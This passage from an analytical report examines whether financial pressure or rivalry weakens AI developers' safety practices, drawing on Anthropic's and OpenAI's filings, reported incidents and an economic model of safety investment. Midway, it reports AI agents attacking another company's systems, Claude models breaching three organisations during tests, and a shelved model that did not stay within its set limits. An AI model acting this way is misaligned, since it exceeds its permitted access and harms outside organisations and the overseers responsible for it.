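Anthropic's quarterly figures are probably unaudited, since US rules require audits only of the full-year accounts in a prospectus. They are still the most reliable in the table, because investors can sue a company that misleads them in a prospectus. OpenAI's finance chief has said publicly that annualised revenue was close to $50 billion at the end of September. That figure partly projects recent sales over a full year. Actual revenue for the quarter, multiplied by four, is about $40 billion. Such a gap is to be expected at a fast-growing company, but developers prefer to quote the higher figure.

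Anyone who screened companies by profit could badly misjudge Anthropic's finances. It lost $104 billion in the first nine months of 2026, mainly because of a charge on its convertible notes, which are loans that investors can exchange for shares. As Anthropic became more valuable, so did the shares it owed those investors, and accounting rules count the increase as a loss. The commentator thezvi, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, notes that the company had raised about $141 billion by the end of June and still had nearly $132 billion in hand. Even operating margin, the measure Rose used for airlines, depends on how it is calculated. For Anthropic's third quarter, thezvi cites a Bloomberg figure of 11% after adjustments, but the unadjusted result was a loss.

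In September, Anthropic held almost twice the money it needed to meet its commitments for the next year. Its IPO then raised about $79.4 billion, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*, and a group of technology companies invested another $26 billion. Most of its commitments fall due later. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity* (2026) reports that Anthropic will pay SpaceXAI, a rival developer that also rents out chips, about $3.1 billion a month once all the capacity is ready. Three months of those payments would equal 55% of Anthropic's third-quarter revenue. It has also promised Google $111 billion, Amazon $110 billion and Microsoft $31 billion, whether or not it uses their computers.

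Anthropic's customers, by contrast, mostly pay for what they use. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday* reports that the company warned investors that this mismatch could leave it short of cash if growth slows, and more likely to default on its financing agreements. Its bonds are rated BB+, one notch below investment grade.

OpenAI has less room for error. It is on track to use up $45 billion of cash in 2026 and another $40 billion in 2027, according to anonymous sources cited by The Information and relayed by Reuters and then CNA's *OpenAI expects cash burn to surge to $45 billion in 2026* (2026). The company expects revenue to triple to $105 billion in 2027. If it does, $130 billion would last a little over three years. If revenue fell 20% short and spending did not change, OpenAI would use up $61 billion in 2027, and at that rate the money would last about two years. Such a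 shortfall is plausible, since one of the Journal's sources said that annualised revenue was nearly 20% below the company's internal forecast in November and had barely grown in two months.

Investors have also become harder to persuade. *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that OpenAI had wanted to raise $30 billion at a valuation of at least $1.4 trillion, but lowered its target to at most $20 billion at $1.25 trillion after demand was weaker than it had hoped. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, has been less specific about when it will list. *OpenAI Could Go Public In 2027 As Greg Brockman Signals IPO Readiness* (Ryan, 2026) quotes him as saying that OpenAI wants to go public when the time is right and that he has never felt more confident.

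OpenAI is missing a revenue target and may be starting to become financially constrained, but it is not in distress. Nvidia and Oracle have reasons to keep it out of distress because it is a major customer of both. Anthropic has even closer ties to Google, which sells it computing power, competes with it and owns a stake in it worth more than $100 billion. Stability AI's suppliers forgave its debts when it could not pay, and suppliers with this much at stake might do the same. But a supplier that earns more when a developer uses more chips has no obvious reason to ask that developer to work more slowly and carefully.

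### Signs that pressure has weakened safeguards

In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy, its own rules for developing dangerous models, and dropped a pledge to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026), the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

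A shortage of money is an unlikely reason for this. Two months earlier, Semafor's *Anthropic reportedly preparing for IPO* (2025) had described a funding round that valued Anthropic at $300 billion and said the company was on course to break even in two years. The new condition also concerns Anthropic's lead over its competitors, which it could lack even after raising another $100 billion.

Anthropic announced the change openly, so it was not evading oversight, and it was subject to little oversight in any case. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) count 12 companies that in 2025 published or updated plans for managing the risks of advanced AI, but note that most such risk management is voluntary. A developer that finds its own voluntary safety rule too expensive can rewrite it without asking a regulator, whereas FirstEnergy needed the nuclear regulator's permission to inspect its reactor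 late.

Anthropic also warned investors that its models might develop too fast for it to put adequate safety measures in place, according to Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*. *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Claude writes much of Anthropic's code and does more and more of its safety research, so a misbehaving model could undermine that research or introduce flaws into later models. In thezvi's reading, Anthropic's core business plan is still to have AI improve itself, and the company expects to lose to its rivals if that fails.

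Anthropic also told investors in its prospectus that spies might get jobs there under false identities and that outsiders might pressure employees to share secrets, according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. David Hsu, a professor at the Wharton School, told CBS that the company was asking investors to fund a race while admitting that "capability could outpace safety".

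These warnings are weak evidence about Anthropic's conduct. Companies list risks partly to protect themselves from lawsuits, so they have a reason to include every risk they can think of. Anthropic devoted 93 of its 335 pages (28%) to risks, while SpaceX devoted at most 15% of its prospectus to them earlier in the year. The difference could reflect candour, cautious lawyers or a more dangerous product. A warning that safety work might fall behind is also not evidence that Anthropic has cut a security budget or shortened a test to save money.

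Anthropic warned investors that the entire insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI accident, which is relevant to Shavell's argument that firms take too little care when they cannot pay for the harm they might cause. However, the company was worth about $1.5 trillion at its offer price, so its owners have far more to lose than the owners of a small laboratory. If a security programme took one percentage point off the yearly chance of an accident that would destroy the company, it would be worth about $15 billion a year to them.

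But if the same accident would cause $10 trillion of harm, the programme would be worth $100 billion a year to society. If Anthropic's value halved, its owners would be willing to pay only $7.5 billion for it. On this reasoning, a falling share price can weaken the incentive to spend on security even at a company with plenty of cash.

### Signs that developers have accepted costs

Several developers slowed some of their work in 2026. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI paused part of the training of its latest models for two weeks that summer. OpenAI announced a wider pause in September, according to the Associated Press, and later shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) says the model had not reliably stayed within the limits OpenAI set.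 Anthropic wrote in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had halted external cybersecurity evaluations and paused some higher-risk training for several weeks. Mark Zuckerberg said Meta had delayed its Muse model over safety and security concerns, according to ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026).

Such pauses can be expensive. Anthropic's commitments for the coming year average $191 million a day, or about $2.7 billion for two weeks, and it has to pay most of that even if it stops training. Chips not used for training can serve customers, so a pause wastes only part of this money. The loss from shelving a finished model is probably harder to recover, since the developer has already paid to train it and has nothing new to sell.

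OpenAI's caution came before its disappointing sales. It paused training in September and cancelled an October release, and its revenue was then flat in October and November. The Journal's sources mainly blamed the poor reception of a later model, GPT-6.2, but the delays may have contributed. If so, caution added to the financial pressure, as NSO's decision to drop risky customers seems to have done. A researcher who knew only that OpenAI had a year of security incidents and a weak fourth quarter could easily conclude that financial trouble had caused the incidents, although the incidents came first.

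It is also unclear how voluntary the pauses were, because OpenAI and Anthropic slowed down only after security incidents. In July OpenAI found that its AI agents had probably attacked another company's systems. Anthropic disclosed the same month that its models had broken into three organisations during badly configured tests dating back to April, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). Customers and officials were bound to ask questions, so each company had reason to protect its reputation as well as to reduce the danger.

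The incidents are hard to blame on a shortage of money. Anthropic had about $132 billion at the end of June and could easily have paid someone to check how it had set up its tests. A shortage of time or experienced staff is a likelier explanation, much as in the metal mines during booms.

Anthropic's dispute with the US military is a better example of a developer risking revenue before an accident forced it to. The company refused to permit all lawful military uses of its models, because these would have included mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. In February 2026 President Trump said he had told all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, and the Department of War designated the company a supply-chain risk. According to Nolan, Anthropic warned investors that the dispute might lead other customers to delay or cancel purchases. A district court largely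 sided with the company in August, but an appeals panel upheld the designation in September.

Anthropic therefore held to one limit at considerable cost in the same month that it loosened another. Competition may explain the difference. A developer that turns down a military contract loses revenue but can keep improving its models, while one that stops training may fall behind its rivals. Refusing the contract could also help sales elsewhere if, as Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has argued, businesses want models they can control and understand.

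On the day of the listing, Amodei promised to take as long as necessary to be confident that Anthropic's systems were safe. "We will not bend to either business or political pressure," he said. That promise is hard to reconcile with a policy that lets the company continue development when it has no clear lead. thezvi also concludes from the prospectus that Anthropic wants the whole industry to slow down but will not do so alone. It will not be clear which position prevails until Anthropic has doubts about a model while a rival is about to release a better one.

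Anthropic's structure gives it some protection from impatient shareholders. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes a public benefit corporation, which must balance shareholders' profits against a public purpose. The seven co-founders control 50.1% of the ordinary vote, and a trust whose members have no financial stake elects most of the directors.

However, shareholders' votes are only one source of pressure. Lenders expect repayment, and employees own shares that they will want to sell at a good price. Stock analysts now follow the company too, so its managers may feel the pressure that Caskey and Ozel studied, to meet analysts' forecasts. Within about two weeks of the listing, Anthropic's shares had traded both below the offer price and 45% above it, so managers who wanted to meet investors' expectations would have had trouble knowing what those were.

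### Too few developers for a statistical test

Researchers could use independent safety ratings to check whether better-funded developers score higher, but there are few developers to compare. Four companies can be ranked in 24 orders, so the safety ranking would match the funding ranking exactly one time in 24 by chance, and would either match or exactly reverse it one time in 12. Researchers usually want a result that chance would produce no more than one time in 20. If a pattern in either direction counts, even a perfect one among four companies would not meet that standard.

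Including all 12 companies that Bengio and colleagues counted would not help much. With 12 data points, a correlation has to reach about 0.58 to be statistically significant. If the true correlation were 0.2, the study would miss it about nine times in ten. Hendrickson and colleagues' study of nuclear utilities had about five times as many data points, and even that was too few to detect such a correlation reliably. Rating the same 12 companies again every year would add less information than it seems to, because a company's finances and habits carry over from one year to the next.

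The companies are also hard to rank by funding, because the ranking depends on the measure used. Anthropic and OpenAI hold similar amounts of money, but OpenAI's operating losses are much larger. Anthropic has promised to spend more in total, while OpenAI has promised more relative to its sales, about 19 years of revenue at the third-quarter rate compared with about 13 for Anthropic. Google and Meta can pay for AI out of their advertising profits, so the accounts of their AI divisions alone would be a poor guide to how much they could spend. A researcher who tried five unrelated measures of funding would have a 23% chance of finding at least one "significant" link by luck alone.

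The companies also differ in age, size and line of business, and 12 data points are too few to adjust for all these differences. Ratings based largely on published policies would not show whether a company follows them. The Davis-Besse nuclear plant had the best possible safety rating when its owner found a hole in the reactor.

### A model of competition and safety spending

There is not enough data to measure the effects of competition, but economists can work out in theory what they should be. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models one provider, such as OpenAI, selling access to an AI model to several competing firms, such as travel agencies that use it to answer customers' questions. If the chatbot gives a customer bad legal advice about cancelling a booking, the agency's reputation suffers. Both the provider and the firms can pay for extra safety training to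 make such mistakes rarer.

The provider moves first and decides how much safety training to pay for. The firms then bargain with it over the price of access, add safety training of their own, and compete for customers. Each firm's cost of serving a customer is

*a + b/(k + n^ρ)^β*

where *a* is the cost with a perfectly trained model and *b* is the penalty for mistakes that more training could prevent. The firm's own safety data is *k* and the provider's is *n*. The exponent *ρ* is less than 1 because general-purpose data is less useful to a travel agency than its own records. The exponent *β* measures how quickly extra data reduces mistakes.

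Each firm wants a certain total amount of safety and buys whatever the provider has not already supplied. Let *A* be how strongly the firm's profit depends on its costs, and *λ* the price of safety data. The firm's target is then

*(βbA/λ)^(1/(1+β))*

If *β* is 1, this becomes a square root, so a firm with four times as much profit at stake wants twice as much safety. Tsoy points out that the cost formula is mathematically identical to one Gordon and Loeb proposed in 2002 for the risk of security breaches.

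Competition affects this target in two ways. It gives each firm more reason to have fewer accidents than its rivals, since customers will switch to safer firms. It also divides the market, so each firm sells less and gains less from preventing accidents. The table applies Tsoy's formulas to a case where *β* is 1 and the firms' products are about halfway between unrelated and identical.

| Competing firms | Safety target of each firm (two firms = 100) | Target as a percentage of the level that would maximise the industry's total profit |
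|---|---|---|
| 2 | 100 | 115% |
| 5 | 83 | 153% |
| 10 | 67 | 200% |

With ten competitors, each firm in the model buys twice as much safety as would be best for the industry's profits, but a third less than it would with only one competitor. Whether competition is good for safety therefore depends on the comparison. Firms buy less as competitors are added because safety is worth less to them. They can always find the money for spending that pays off, so the fall is not evidence about firms that are short of cash, although Tsoy attributes it to lower profits reducing firms' ability to invest.

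The provider tends to buy too little safety training, because the training benefits every customer but the provider has to bargain for a share of that benefit. Suppose it charges a flat subscription, gets half of the benefit in bargaining, and *ρ* is one half. If its customers also pay for some safety training, the provider will buy only a quarter of the amount that would be best for the industry. A provider that charges by usage, as Anthropic mostly does, buys even less.

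Tsoy also finds that minimum safety standards never reduce total safety spending in the model, although very strict ones could drive the provider out of the market. This finding contradicts an earlier model by Laufer and colleagues, in which a weak standard could make safety worse. Tsoy attributes the difference to the earlier model's simpler cost assumptions and lack of competing firms.

The model has limited relevance to OpenAI and Anthropic. It has only one provider, so the competition is among travel agencies, not developers. It covers frequent, minor mistakes and leaves out catastrophes, which are the main reason to worry about a frontier developer's security. It also assumes that regulators enforce their rules perfectly, so nobody in it can evade oversight.

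### Shortage of money or rivalry

Rivalry between developers can lead to carelessness even if both are rich. Suppose two developers share a $10 billion market, and each can either test its next model for another month or release it early. If both make the same choice, each gets $5 billion. If only one releases early, it gets $7 billion and the other gets $3 billion. Releasing early costs a developer an average of $1 billion in accidents.

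If both companies wait, each makes $5 billion, and if both rush, each makes $4 billion. But each makes more by rushing, whatever the other does. Rushing earns it $6 billion instead of $5 billion if the other waits, and $4 billion instead of $3 billion if the other rushes. Giving both an extra $100 billion would not change this incentive, because they would have the money whether they rushed or waited. A rule that made both wait would change the outcome, and each would make $5 billion instead of $4 billion.

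The opposite is true of a developer that has no rivals but needs sales this month to pay its staff. A loan would let it finish its tests, but a rule that made it wait might bankrupt it. So one way to tell the two pressures apart is to see what happens when a developer raises a lot of money. If it had been cutting corners on testing because it lacked cash, its testing should improve. If rivalry was the reason, little should change, and the developer might even speed up because it can afford more chips.

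The available evidence suggests that Anthropic is under more pressure from its rivals than from a shortage of money. Its revised policy makes pausing depend on its lead over competitors, and its preference for companies to slow down together fits a fear of losing ground. Its record after November 2026 will be a useful test of this explanation, because the listing removed any immediate shortage of money but did not reduce competition.

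The two pressures are harder to separate at OpenAI. When customers switch to a rival's model, OpenAI loses revenue but its computing bills do not shrink, so competition could lead to a shortage of money within a few quarters. If OpenAI tested its models less thoroughly before its planned listing in 2027, an outsider could blame the missed revenue target, the competition from Anthropic, or the wish to impress new shareholders.

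Google and Meta would make a better comparison because both have enough money to fall behind for a while. If they also rushed their releases whenever a rival pulled ahead, financial pressure could not be the main reason. Meta did wait in one case, when it delayed Muse, although Zuckerberg suggested at the same time that the industry as a whole did not need to slow down.
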